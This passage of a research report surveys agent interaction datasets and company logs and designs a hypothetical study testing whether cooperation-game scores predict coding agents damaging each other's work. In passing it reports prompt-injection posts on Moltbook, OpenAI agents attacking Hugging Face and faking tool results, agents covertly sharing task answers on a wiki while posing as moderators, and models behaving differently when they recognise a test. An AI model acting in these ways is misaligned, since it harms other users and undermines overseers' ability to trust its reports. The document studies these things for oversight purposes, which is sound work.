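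*The Moltbook Observatory Archive* (Gautam, Olstad and colleagues, 2026) contains 2,615,098 posts and 1,213,007 comments from up to April 14. For each post, it lists the author's name and ID, the forum, title, text, time, votes and number of comments. Each comment includes the ID of its post and of any comment it answers, so researchers can reconstruct the threads. Agent profiles contain a description, follower counts and a field for the owner's X handle.

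The archive doesn't record which model an agent runs on. *Do Recommendation Algorithms Work When Users Are LLM Agents?* (2026) reports that an agent may run on several models and that its configuration files stay on private machines Moltbook can't read. Researchers could search for agents that name their own model, but nobody verifies these claims, and an owner can switch models without changing the profile. Wrong labels make models look more alike than they are. Suppose agents built on one model keep 80% of their promises and agents built on another keep 60%. If a fifth of the agents under each label really run on the other model, the recorded rates are 76% and 64%, so the gap shrinks from 20 points to 12.

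Researchers also can't tell how much of the behavior on Moltbook comes from people. Owners write files that set an agent's beliefs, personality and posting rules, and *When Agents Talk* (2026) compares the result to a programmable persona. *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) reports that the posts that made Moltbook famous, such as claims of consciousness, came overwhelmingly from agents with strong signs of direct human prompting. In the site's first days, a security flaw let anyone impersonate any agent, according to TechRadar's *Everything you need to know about Moltbook*. Gautam and colleagues describe Moltbook's posters as exclusively autonomous agents, but it seems safer to accept the conclusion of *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (2026), which uses a separate collection of Moltbook data, that researchers can't determine whether an account is autonomous, directed by a person or operated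 by one.

Researchers can't see the instructions people gave the agents in these public records, which makes the records difficult to use in a validation study. If people who want a provocative agent tend to pick the same model, that model will look hostile whatever its own tendencies are. Human instructions alone wouldn't rule out a validation study, since a firm also instructs its purchasing agent.

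Long exchanges are rare on Moltbook. In the data behind *The Moltbook Illusion*, 93.8% of comments replied to a post rather than to another comment, and agents almost never reciprocated comments. *Topological Collapse of Higher-Order Interactions Bottlenecks Collective Intelligence in AI Agent Societies* (Lu, Meng and colleagues, 2026) reports that 93.5% of posts got no reply. That figure is probably too high, because the paper's dataset had 3.16 million comments, while the platform reported 14.3 million by late March. Gautam and colleagues' archive likewise has no stored comments for about 93% of posts, but the platform's own counts show that 28% received at least one.

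A study of interactions should therefore start from a fuller collection. *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* uses about 11 million comments, or 79% of the total from the platform's first two months. De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026) analyzed more than 19 million in *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*.

Agents have little to gain or lose in most of these exchanges. They can get votes and followers. Many also post commands to create crypto tokens, but posting one isn't a deal with another agent. *When AI Agents Teach Each Other* (2026) describes an early sample in which these commands made up 58% of the posts.

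Prompt injection is the conduct with the clearest potential for harm. An agent posts text meant to make any agent that reads it follow the writer's instructions. Gautam and colleagues flagged 9,247 such posts by 1,746 agents by matching phrases, so the count could include posts that quote an attack to warn others. A successful attack could make an owner lose money or have private data exposed, but the archive doesn't record what agents did after reading the posts.

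### Agents on GitHub

The stakes are higher on GitHub, where developers keep the code of real software projects. A contributor proposes a change as a pull request, and the project's maintainers merge or reject it. Three collections record what AI agents do there:

| | AIDev | SWE-chat | AgentLogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 932,791 pull requests | Nearly 18,000 conversations | 635,886 sessions |
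| Projects | 116,211 | 707 | 40,565 |
| Contents | Pull requests, with comments and reviews for 33,596 of them | Developers' prompts, the agent's actions, and who wrote which code | Prompts, reasoning, actions and their results |

*AIDev* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026) covers five coding products, including OpenAI Codex, GitHub Copilot and Claude Code. *SWE-chat* (2026) covers agents working with their users, not with other agents. Its data come from developers who installed a logging tool and chose to save the logs. Developers didn't have to opt in to *AgentLogs* (Richards, Horikawa and colleagues, 2026), because GitHub displays the sessions of its cloud agents on public projects. *AgentLogs* also includes failed sessions, so it counts agents that abandon their work.

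AIDev identifies the product from bot accounts, labels and commit data (*Security in the Age of AI Teammates*, 2026), but the product name doesn't reliably identify the model. Copilot accounts for 98.8% of the runs in AgentLogs, yet Anthropic's Claude models powered 56% of the sessions and OpenAI's GPT models 17.5%, with the model unrecorded for another 25%. Because one product runs several models, researchers can compare models that worked inside nearly the same scaffold. However, almost all the usable sessions come from two developers' models, which is far too few to show that a game score predicts behavior across developers.

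AgentLogs also records each session from one agent's side. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes logs of an agent's own tool calls from logs of what agents send one another. AgentLogs covers tool calls in great detail, but messages from others often appear only where the recorded agent read them. Richards and colleagues warn that such context can be hard to extract reliably.

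### How often two people's agents meet on GitHub

AgentLogs allows a rough estimate of how often agents started by different people work on the same code at the same time, which none of these sources reports. Its projects had about nine tasks each over 72 weeks, and a task is usually one pull request. Suppose the tasks were spread evenly and each stayed open for a week. About one of the 36 possible pairs of tasks in a project would then overlap in time. If different people started the two tasks in a quarter of overlapping pairs, and a tenth of those pairs changed the same file, there would be one such pair in every 40 projects, or about 1,000 among the 363,624 tasks.

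The quarter and the tenth are guesses. Uneven activity could also raise the total, since a project with 90 tasks has 4,005 pairs, more than 100 times as many as a project with nine tasks. Most meetings would then occur in a few busy projects, and a study's findings would mainly describe those projects. Researchers could replace the guesses with counts, because AgentLogs records who started each session and which files the agent edited.

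Agents probably meet much more often when one reviews another's code. *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* (2026) cites a finding that automated review has overtaken human review in projects that adopted coding agents. For two weeks in late 2025, GitHub seems to have recorded requests for Copilot reviews as agent sessions, and these requests made up 35,080 of the 54,299 sessions. Some of the reviews may have been of code written by people. In many others, the agents that wrote and reviewed the code probably worked for the same project. The two agents act for different principals only when an outsider's agent submits code that the maintainers' agent reviews.

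These reviews could still provide a usable criterion. If a reviewer points out a bug and the author's agent promises to fix it, later changes to the code show whether it did. If the agent breaks its promise, the maintainers have to find the bug again or fix it themselves. AIDev's 33,596 pull requests with comments, reviews and commits would be a good place to try this, but Codex wrote 21,799 of them and Claude Code only 459, so comparisons between products would be very uneven.

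### Wiki posts by self-described OpenAI agents

collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* came out in September 2026 with about 18,000 posts that AI agents had left on a small German-language wiki. The agents were working on timed web-research tasks and used the wiki to exchange answers, which their developers hadn't intended. The collection includes dates, page histories and the names the agents gave themselves, so researchers can follow requests for help and the replies.

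Nobody outside OpenAI can confirm who wrote the posts. The agents said they came from OpenAI, but some also posed as the site's moderators. The researchers' copy of the site excludes personal information and nearly all human activity, and a few deleted pages are lost. The researchers had no access to the agents' reasoning and couldn't tell whether the tasks were part of training or testing.

The collection also leaves out agents that never posted, so it can't show what share of agents shared answers. If 500 did, that would be most of them if 600 had the chance, but less than 1% if 60,000 did. The collection doesn't include official task scores either, so an agent's claim that an answer worked may be the only evidence of the outcome. Even with verified identities, all the agents would apparently come from one developer, so the posts couldn't show whether models with higher game scores behave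 better.

### Payments without proof of delivery

Payment records look more promising because they involve real money. Under the x402 payment protocol, software requests a paid web service, receives a price, and signs a payment in a digital currency tied to the dollar. An intermediary then records the payment on a blockchain, a public ledger. In *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026) counted 136.7 million such payments, worth $44.1 million in total, on the blockchain Base over 280 days.

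Most of the payments weren't trades between independent parties. In 21% of payments, the money went back to the same wallet or circulated in a closed group of wallets, and another 64% stayed within a cluster of linked wallets. Intermediaries covered the transaction fees, so an operator could inflate the number of payments almost for free. Only $187,861 demonstrably reached an independent service that Ling and colleagues could name, though up to $20.3 million might be genuine.

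The ledger records the payer, payee, amount and time of each payment, but not which model made it or whether a model was involved at all. Payments to advertised services followed a daily cycle, which suggests that human demand drove many of them. The ledger also doesn't record whether the seller delivered. Researchers can therefore see the equivalent of what Player A handed over in Karlan's trust game in Peru, but not of what Player B gave back, which was the choice that predicted loan repayment.

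ERC-8004 is a blockchain standard that lets agents register an identity and lets clients rate them, optionally attaching proof of an x402 payment. A rating with this proof would link a real purchase to the buyer's opinion of what they received. In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) examined more than 170,000 registered agents and 150,000 ratings on three blockchains, and found that few ratings had any link to a verifiable interaction. Between 59% and 91% of reviewers, depending on the blockchain, showed signs of being coordinated fake accounts. On Base, 87% of rated agents had no valid rating left after the researchers removed suspicious ratings. Faking or ruining a reputation typically cost less than six cents.

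Besides a payment and a rating, better records would include evidence of the agent's authority to pay, its budget, its counterparty and the policy it had to follow. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) lists these kinds of evidence and reports that no common standard for them has emerged. A validation study would also need the model's name and version.

### Games and simulated markets

Researchers who run their own games can record everything missing from these sources except real stakes. For *Agent Island*, Murphy (2026) published logs of 999 games played by 49 models from 12 developers. Each game starts with seven models under anonymous names. In each round, they talk privately in pairs, make public speeches and vote one player out, until two remain. The eliminated players then choose the winner. The logs contain the models' names, private messages, votes and stated reasons, as well as the result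 of each game.

If one player privately promises to spare another and then votes against it, the log contains both the promise and the vote. The mixed groups also help separate an agent's own conduct from its partners' influence. With 21 pairs per game, each pair of models met about 18 times on average, though some models played very few games. Pairings seem to matter. When the two finalists came from different developers, voters from the same developer as a finalist were 8.3 percentage points more likely to support that finalist than other voters were.

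Murphy cautions that the stakes in Agent Island are low and that agents may behave differently when the stakes are higher. The game also rewards only the winner, so breaking a promise may be ordinary strategy. Even if a Prisoner's Dilemma score predicted broken promises in Agent Island, it would only be predicting behavior in another game.

*BazaarBench* (2026) is closer to a purchasing agent's work. Its agents buy and sell used goods in a simulated market, and the log records every action, who took it and what happened. The log also lists each item's true condition separately from the seller's description, so researchers can identify false claims without relying on buyers' complaints. If a game score failed to predict false claims in this market, it would be a doubtful choice for a study of real sellers.

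Such logs are useful for practicing how to code promises and lies before researchers seek access to companies' records of real dealings. The table compares all the sources with the four requirements:

| Source | Model identity | Both sides | Real stakes | Recorded outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moltbook archive | Unverified claims only | Partly, with many comments missing | Very few | Votes and comments |
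| AIDev | Product, not model | Partly, through comments and reviews | Yes | Fate of the pull request |
| SWE-chat | Separates the agent's code from the user's | User and agent, not two agents | Yes | Code produced |
| AgentLogs | Yes, for 75% of sessions | Mostly one agent's side | Yes | Fate of the session and pull request |
| Wiki posts | Self-described, one developer | Posts only | Success on a timed task | No official scores |
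| x402 payments | No | Payer and payee, but no messages | Yes, where the trade is genuine | Payment, but not delivery |
| ERC-8004 ratings | No | Mostly the client's side | Rarely verifiable | Ratings, many of them suspect |
| Agent Island | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| BazaarBench | Yes, set by the researchers | Yes | No | Yes |

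## Interaction logs held by companies and who may read them

Suppose one firm's purchasing agent orders 200 parts from another firm's sales agent through an online marketplace. The developer of each agent's model may have a log of everything that agent read and wrote, including its reasoning. The marketplace has a record of whether the parts arrived, but it may not know which models made the deal. To test whether models that score higher in cooperation games keep more promises, researchers would have to combine the model's name from one company with the delivery record from another.

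### What Microsoft recorded

*Agentic Coding in the Wild* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) described 13.5 million sessions that 3.2 million people had with GitHub Copilot's coding agent in the first week of June 2026. Most of the researchers work at Microsoft, which owns GitHub. Their records contained the time, length and model name of every model call, and the name of every tool used and whether it worked. The researchers didn't collect prompts, replies, code or the details that agents passed to tools. They published only aggregates, not the logs, as Richards and colleagues point out.

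Logs that exclude what users and models wrote can still show how reliably agents work. In one set, tools failed in 9% of turns (a turn is one user request and everything the agent then does), and retries could require up to four times as much computing. But if a purchasing agent overdrew a shared budget, the logs would show a successful call to the payment tool, as they would for a legitimate payment. *Understanding KV Residency in Production-Scale Agentic LLM Workloads* (2026) covers another 13.9 million sessions, from Microsoft 365, and also excludes what users and models wrote.

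Releasing the text of the Copilot sessions wouldn't solve the shortage of models. The sessions involved slightly more than 27 models, many of them presumably related, so a study of them would probably still miss a modest correlation between game scores and conduct.

### What METR could see at OpenAI

OpenAI gave outsiders much deeper access after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. It invited Wijk and colleagues to its offices for two days and then asked them back twice, for six days in total. OpenAI set the period they could investigate, June 26 to July 13, and the two sides agreed on seven questions, one of them at OpenAI's request. The investigators took no payment but used about $400,000 in free API credits.

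They received about 1.2 million entries from the agents' message board and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' raw reasoning. They also spoke with nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. They couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves, though OpenAI supplied more data several times when they asked. They also couldn't run the model behind about 95% of the agents, and OpenAI said its own researchers didn't have access to that model either.

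OpenAI picked the first 285 or so transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion. It found most of the rest by searching for agents that used the message board. This is a sensible way to investigate an incident, but it leaves out most of the tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI launched. A validation study also needs agents that had the same opportunity and behaved well. A random sample of them would be enough, if OpenAI disclosed what fraction it drew.

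Even with these records, Wijk and colleagues had to reconstruct the times of individual actions, and most transcripts were missing a little of the agent's activity. About 7% of transcripts contained tool results that agents had faked, in every detected case as a small test. Researchers who study broken promises should therefore compare an agent's log with records the agent can't alter, such as a marketplace's delivery data.

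OpenAI let the investigators describe the general terms of their work but could redact any other non-public information. It let them publish at most 30 verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning, while their private report had more than 100. They say OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note otherwise. They stand by their findings, but say they knew the report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future and that this affected some decisions during drafting. Researchers who need a company's logs year after year would feel the same pressure.

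### Seven barriers

Privacy is the most obvious barrier to giving researchers these logs. A person who lets a developer process a message hasn't necessarily agreed to let researchers read it, and the other party to a deal may have no agreement with that developer. Removing names may not be enough, because details such as an unusual part and a delivery date can still identify the buyer.

Logs also contain business secrets. OpenAI redacted some details of how it had trained and used the main model in the Hugging Face incident. A purchasing agent's log could reveal to suppliers the highest price its firm would pay.

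Companies may also worry that a count of their agents' broken promises could become evidence against them in a lawsuit. California has sued OpenAI, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the state's attorney general called the Hugging Face incident one of 80 that showed a "loss of control".

Even if a developer is willing to have its logs studied, a business customer has to consent too if its contract limits how the developer may use its data. OpenAI's forecasts of misbehavior in ChatGPT left out business accounts and API traffic, where most purchasing agents would be.

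Short log retention is a problem when outcomes take time. If a developer deletes logs after 30 days and an agent has promised to deliver parts in 60, the record of the promise is gone before anyone can tell whether the agent kept it. Researchers would have to start the study before the deals are made and arrange for the company to extract promises as agents make them.

Many logs don't identify the agent. Microsoft's telemetry has identifiers for users, subscriptions, machines and sessions, but a firm may run several purchasing agents under one subscription, each with different instructions. The firm may also change those instructions during a study.

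Finally, two companies usually have no shared identifier for joining their records. Microsoft's anonymized identifiers link events across its own tables but would not appear in a marketplace's records. Suppose the marketplace handles 50,000 orders a day and researchers can match orders only by minute and price. About 35 orders arrive each minute, and if each price accounts for one order in 100, nearly 30% of orders will have at least one false match. An order number that both companies log would solve this. Each company could use the same secret key to turn the number into a code, so that researchers could match the codes without learning the order numbers.

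### No general legal right to logs

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act comes closest to giving researchers a right to read these logs. It lets vetted researchers request data, through a national regulator, from very large online platforms and search engines (those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU). The research must concern systemic risks in the EU, which include harm to consumer protection. A developer's API probably doesn't count as a platform or a search engine, but a big marketplace can qualify, and a study of sales agents that mislead buyers might meet the systemic-risk requirement. The marketplace could still ask the regulator to change the request to protect trade secrets, and it could supply only the data it has, which may not include the names of the models behind the agents.

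Once its rules for high-risk systems apply, the EU AI Act will require companies to keep these systems' automatic logs for at least six months. Regulators will be able to demand the logs, but researchers won't. The high-risk list covers uses such as hiring and credit scoring, so it would leave out most purchasing agents. The European Commission can choose independent experts to help it evaluate general-purpose models.

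California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents to state officials, but neither gives researchers access to logs. A state law that required audits would normally give access to the auditor a company hires, who might not be interested in cooperation games.

The White House accord of September 2026 doesn't give researchers a right to read the logs either, so for now they mostly have to negotiate access. The companies that signed it pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that this oversight is voluntary and that the companies keep considerable control over what outsiders see.

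### Studying logs that stay private

Companies can most easily share totals that they compute themselves. These could be enough for the main test, which needs only a few totals per model. For 27 models, a table of 729 cells could show how many promises each model made to each other model and how many it kept. Researchers could estimate actor and partner effects from that table without reading any messages. They would also want separate totals by type of job and spending limit, since firms may give riskier work to particular models. But they couldn't check what the company had counted as a promise.

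Researchers can fix the definition by sending their own code for the company to run. They could send the same code to several companies and publish it before any results exist. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports a similar proposal from METR, which wants outsiders to run AI classifiers over training data when investigating incidents. To estimate how often the code makes mistakes, researchers could send 200 invented conversations with known answers. If it got 20 wrong, the true error rate would probably be between 7% and 15%, though real conversations may be harder to classify.

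Reading real conversations requires a secure research room, where researchers see the raw records but take out only approved results. METR's visits to OpenAI worked much like this. If each judgment took ten minutes, three people working eight hours a day for six days could judge about 430 interactions, with two people judging each one. That would be enough to check a classifier but not to measure rare conflicts. Many of OpenAI's transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so Wijk and colleagues had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which made errors that the investigators sometimes didn't notice for a while.

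Researchers can use donated logs without a developer's permission, but these logs tend to be few and unrepresentative. Richards and colleagues describe TraceLab, a collection from 43 developers that leaves out the prompts, tool inputs and agents' output. They also warn that SWE-chat's opt-in logs are biased toward successful work. Donations rarely cover both sides of a deal. If 5% of firms donated independently of one another, researchers would have both sides of only one deal in 400. Recruiting pairs of firms that already trade with each other would work better.

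### Evaluators inside the laboratories

In September 2026, AI companies committed to giving outside evaluators employee-like access to training, evaluation and deployment, according to Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026). A study of cooperation would need the deployment access. On October 15, Anthropic announced that it had started giving a METR team such access and that METR would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic is also working with Accenture, a consulting firm that already runs a joint business group with it. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

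OpenAI named four assessors on November 16, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*:

| Assessor | What it will examine | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine oversight, in training, tests and internal use | Needs OpenAI's confirmation or independent evidence to publish what staff say |
| METR | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than METR had proposed |
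| Transluce | OpenAI's alignment tests, with many transcripts from past training and test runs | Can't publish results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Writes mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

These terms fall short of what OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged on September 12. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says Transluce will have access for six weeks from early December, but that this access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI decides on any request for more access, but Transluce can publicly report what it asked for and whether OpenAI agreed. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month stay by six people and a similar right to explain the limits of the work.

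Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, objected that nobody had access to OpenAI's internal Slack and that only two assessors seemed able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that there are no standards for embedded evaluation yet and that it expects to deepen the arrangements, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) criticized OpenAI's power to approve many of the assessors and choose which staff they may speak to. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agreed that the program doesn't meet Altman's pledge but welcomed it as a voluntary step with credible partners.

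For a study of cooperation, which records evaluators can read matters more than whether they can read Slack. OpenAI says its first assessments focus on models during training and internal use, so none of the four announced projects covers customers' agents dealing with other firms' agents. Even full access to OpenAI's logs would give an evaluator internal records for OpenAI's models only, and testing whether game results correlate with deployed behavior requires models from many developers. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* is a precedent for covering several companies. Each participant gave METR access to its most capable internal models and non-public information, METR wrote each one a private report, and the participants approved what METR could disclose in the public version. A validation study could collect promise-keeping rates in the same way, provided that no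 company could withdraw its figures after seeing them.

The routes would support different parts of such a study:

| Route | Conduct rates for each model | Checking individual judgments | Both sides of a deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggregates from the company | Yes, by the company's definitions | No | Totals only, from a shared platform or joined records |
| Researchers' code run by the company | Yes, by the same definitions everywhere | Only on invented cases | If the companies share a key |
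| Secure research room | For a sample | Yes | If both companies supply records |
| Donated logs | For a few models and self-selected users | Yes, if the text is included | If both firms donate |
| OpenAI's embedded assessors, on present terms | No | Yes, for training, tests and internal use | Only among OpenAI's own agents |

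## A validation study designed step by step

Suppose researchers want to test the claim that a battery of cooperation games, scored before a model's release, predicts how often agents built on that model damage or preserve another party's work in shared codebases over the next 90 days. The study described here is hypothetical, and its numbers are illustrative:

| | Illustrative number |
|---|---|
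| Models in the main study | 36, three from each of 12 families |
| Models in the follow-up | 12, all released later |
| Encounters between two parties' agents | 18,000 in 90 days |
| Chances for each model to damage a partner's work | 1,000 |
| Average damage rate | 4% of chances |

### The claim and its limits

*Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (2026) describes a suitable setting. Several programmers each give separate tasks in the same codebase to their own coding agent, which may not know about the other agents. In the study, an encounter occurs when agents working for two different parties need to change the same file within a week. An agent damages its partner's work if it deletes, overwrites or disables that work without permission and hasn't restored it by the time it finishes. Otherwise it preserves the work.

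An agent does damage if it resolves a merge conflict by discarding its partner's change without permission. The conflict itself isn't damage, because the software that combines the two changes stops until the conflict is resolved. The resolution can determine whether a whole file is kept or deleted. In *AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub* (2026), 27% of the conflicts arose because one agent had edited a file that another had deleted.

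"Release" here means the day a coding platform first offers a model to its customers. Some of the 36 models will already be available elsewhere by then, so only the 12 later models can test forecasts made before the public could use a model anywhere.

A positive result would apply to coding agents on similar platforms. It wouldn't show that the games predict how purchasing agents treat suppliers, or that high-scoring models are safe for their own users. An agent that abandons its task does no damage, so the researchers also report how often each model completes its own work.

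Official guidance covers only part of such a study. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a publication of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science written by government bodies from nine countries and the EU, says evaluators should document whether a benchmark measures something directly or predicts a later outcome. It does not cover tests of what models tend to do, tests of agents or the interpretation of results. A draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), described in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, covers agents, but only in automated benchmarks.

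### Games that resemble the conflict

The battery has three games, each with a different temptation that an agent might face in a shared codebase:

- *Chicken.* A player can press on or give way, and both get nothing if neither gives way.
- *Destruction.* A player can gain 1 point by destroying something worth 3 points to the partner.
- *Repair.* A player can pay 1 point to restore 3 points that the partner lost by accident.

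A model's score is the share of its choices in which it gives way, leaves the partner's points alone or restores them. The three games count equally, and the researchers predict that models with higher scores will do less damage. *Measurement to Meaning* (2025), a framework for judging AI evaluations, also includes checking whether a test covers all the relevant cases. A test with only the destruction game would miss agents that break a partner's code by accident and leave it broken.

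The researchers write ten versions of each game. One is about two editors sharing a document, another is about two crews sharing a workshop, and none includes a payoff table. This should make the games harder to recognize as tests.

Some games will probably still be recognizable as tests after rewording. The researchers have a separate model label each game record as a test or real use, as Williams and colleagues did. They then check whether the models rank differently on the wordings most often labeled as tests than on those least often labeled that way. If the rankings differ, some models may be responding to being tested, and the researchers can replace the obvious wordings before they finalize the scores.

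### Reliability before deployment

Each model plays every wording 20 times, because Kumar and colleagues found that 20 runs gave a reasonably stable score. Their six games took a median of 1.5 minutes per run, so 200 runs at that speed would take about five hours per model.

To measure reliability, the researchers compare the models' scores on five wordings with their scores on the other five. A correlation of 0.67 between the halves implies a reliability of 0.80 for all ten, the minimum for the study to continue. If reliability is lower, they add wordings before starting the rest of the study, which takes 90 days.

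### Models, scaffolds and capability

Models count as one family if they share a developer, base weights or training data. The researchers choose three models of different sizes and generations from each family, so that they can compare models within and across families. With 36 models, the study has at best an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of about 0.45, and would often miss a weaker one.

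They also have to keep the scaffold fixed, because it can make it easy or nearly impossible for an agent to do damage. *Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management* (2026) describes two arrangements. Usually each agent works in its own copy of the code, and somebody merges the copies later. The alternative is a shared workspace that rejects an agent's edit if the file has changed since the agent last read it. An agent that would have overwritten its partner's work with separate copies may get an error message in the shared workspace.

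Each agent works in a separate copy and merges its own changes, so it can discard its partner's work. Every model runs in the same two scaffolds, only one of which lets agents message each other. The researchers also hold constant the agents' instructions, their permissions and what they can see of their partner's changes.

To measure capability, the study averages several public benchmarks and adds a merging test, which gives the model two compatible changes and tells it to keep both. A model that fails this test may destroy a partner's work through incompetence, which a buyer could discover without cooperation games.

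### Sealed forecasts

Before the 90 days begin, the researchers file their plan with a public registry. The plan contains the scoring and analysis code, the definition of damage, the capability scores, the rules for excluding data and the thresholds for each conclusion. It also contains their forecast for the main study, a ranking of the 36 models by game score. They can't forecast damage rates yet because nobody has related the scores to damage.

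The registry dates the forecast but keeps it private until day 90, so that nobody supervises low-scoring agents more closely because of it. The game wordings stay private too, so that developers can't train on them. The researchers publish a digital fingerprint of the wordings, a short code that would no longer match if anyone edited the file.

All 36 models run during the same 90 days, and the platform keeps their versions and system prompts fixed. Williams and colleagues found that a typical kind of misbehavior in ChatGPT varied more during one model's deployment than from one model to the next, although changes to the system prompt may explain some of this. Researchers who observed one model in March and another in June could mistake change over time for a difference between models.

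### Random routing

Customers don't choose models at random. Suppose two models each damage a partner's work in 2% of encounters in quiet codebases and 8% in busy ones. If customers use model A in busy codebases 70% of the time and model B only 20% of the time, the recorded damage rates will be 6.2% for A and 3.2% for B. Model A will look almost twice as harmful, and if it happened to score low on a cooperation game, the game would seem to have predicted the difference.

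*Asymmetric Repository Lineage Modeling and Verifier-Guided Coordination in Concurrent AI Coding Agents* (2026) shows how much the choice of codebase can affect a comparison. Pairs of changes conflicted 42% of the time when they came from different coding products and 20% of the time when they came from the same one. Among 60 codebases that had both kinds of pair, the rates were 43% and 28%, and the difference was no longer statistically significant. Comparing within codebases removes some of the bias, but customers may still give harder tasks to particular models within one codebase.

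Random routing deals with both problems. When a customer submits a task, the platform randomly assigns it one of the 36 models and one of the two scaffolds. The researchers analyze the task under the assigned model, even if the customer later switches to another, because customers may switch when an agent causes trouble.

They also have to identify encounters in a way that doesn't depend on how the agents behave. If an encounter required both agents to have edited the same file, an agent would get no credit for carefully avoiding its partner's files. So before each draw, a program predicts which files the task will need and looks for other parties' tasks from the past week that need the same ones.

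Routing is the step most likely to fail. Firms pick models for price, security and quality, and few will want a weak model on work they care about. An encounter also qualifies only if both parties accept the models they are assigned. If 20% of customers agree, independently of one another, only 4% of encounters will qualify.

The study may also need too many tasks. The earlier rough guesses about public projects imply about one encounter for every 360 tasks, so the study would need 6.5 million tasks. In codebases ten times as busy, the same guesses give about 580,000 tasks, or 14.5 million if only 4% of encounters qualify. A small platform wouldn't have enough tasks. One as large as GitHub Copilot, which recorded 13.5 million agent sessions in a week, might, although one task can take several sessions.

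As a compromise, each customer could list a few acceptable models, and the platform could pick one of them at random. The researchers would then compare two models only among customers who had accepted both. This keeps the assignment random but leaves few comparisons between strong and weak models. Either way, the platform should keep backups that the agents can't reach, so customers can recover anything an agent destroys.

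### Changing partners and blind coding

The platform draws a model for each task separately, so every model meets every other about 28 times and occasionally meets a copy of itself. These pairings matter because Potter and colleagues found more cooperation between similar models. The agents don't learn which model their partner runs on.

Software then flags every case in which a partner's tests passed before an agent's change and failed afterward, or in which a partner's code disappeared. Suppose it flags 2,880 cases, or 8% of the 36,000 chances for damage. People who aren't told which model was involved then decide whether each case meets the definition. They also judge 1,000 unflagged cases chosen at random. If they found damage in five of those, the software would have missed about 166 cases overall, and the researchers could correct the rates. With three people per case and ten minutes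 per judgment, the work would take about 1,940 hours, roughly a year for one full-time employee.

An AI judge would be cheaper, but it may not agree closely enough with people. In an experiment Caban cites, two people agreed with each other at 0.84 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A single AI judge agreed with people at 0.57, a panel of three AI judges at 0.43 and a simple text-matching program at 0.05. Caban proposes a minimum agreement of 0.70 for safety ratings and 0.80 for ratings that decide whether a system is deployed. Buyers would use this battery to choose agents, so the study uses the 0.80 minimum. It first tests the coding instructions on 200 practice cases.

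Coders also need to see the same kind of evidence each time. In *AgentStripes* (Naik, Poudel and colleagues, 2026), AI judges rated how well developers had engineered 30 agents. When the judges saw the same evidence again, 27 of the 30 ratings stayed the same, but only 11 of 22 did when the evidence changed. In the codebase study, every coder therefore gets both tasks, both sets of changes, the test results and any messages between the agents, with model and product names removed. An agent's writing style could still reveal its model, so coders also guess the model, and the researchers check whether the guesses are more accurate than chance.

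### The regression

Let *p* be the probability that an agent built on model *i* damages the work of an agent built on model *j*. The researchers estimate

ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = *α* + *β*·*G*ᵢ + *γ*·*C*ᵢ + *δ*ₛ + *f*ₖ + *u*ᵢ + *v*ⱼ + *q*ₕ

*G*ᵢ is the model's game score and *C*ᵢ its capability score, both in standard deviations. *δ*ₛ accounts for the scaffold, *f*ₖ for the model's family, *u*ᵢ for traits specific to the model, *v*ⱼ for the partner's model and *q*ₕ for the codebase. Kumar and colleagues left out *f*ₖ and *u*ᵢ when they predicted the science reports.

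The main result is *β*, which is easier to interpret as the odds ratio *e*^*β*. An odds ratio of 0.80 means that a model that scores one standard deviation higher on the games has 20% lower odds of damaging a partner's work. At an average damage rate of 4%, that is about 8 fewer damaging acts per 1,000 encounters.

Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in a report for NIST, argue for using this type of regression, a generalized linear mixed model, to analyze benchmark results. They illustrate it with 22 models on three benchmarks and say that in many cases it measures uncertainty more precisely than current techniques. Their data were test answers, so the codebase study needs extra terms for partners and families. The researchers running the codebase study report separately whether the battery predicts differences between families and differences within them.

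### Baselines and later models

After the 90 days, the researchers freeze the fitted equation and use it to forecast damage rates for 12 models that the platform hasn't yet released. Eight come from families in the main study and four from new developers. The platform then routes tasks to these models for another 90 days.

The battery has to improve on forecasts that anyone with the platform's records could make without games. Suppose that models' true damage rates center on 4%, that a model one standard deviation above average has a rate of 6.4%, and that the recorded rates of related models correlate at 0.5. The baselines might then perform like this:

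| Forecast for a new model | Typical error |
|---|---|
| Average rate of all earlier models | 1.73-fold |
| Same rate as its predecessor | 1.73-fold |
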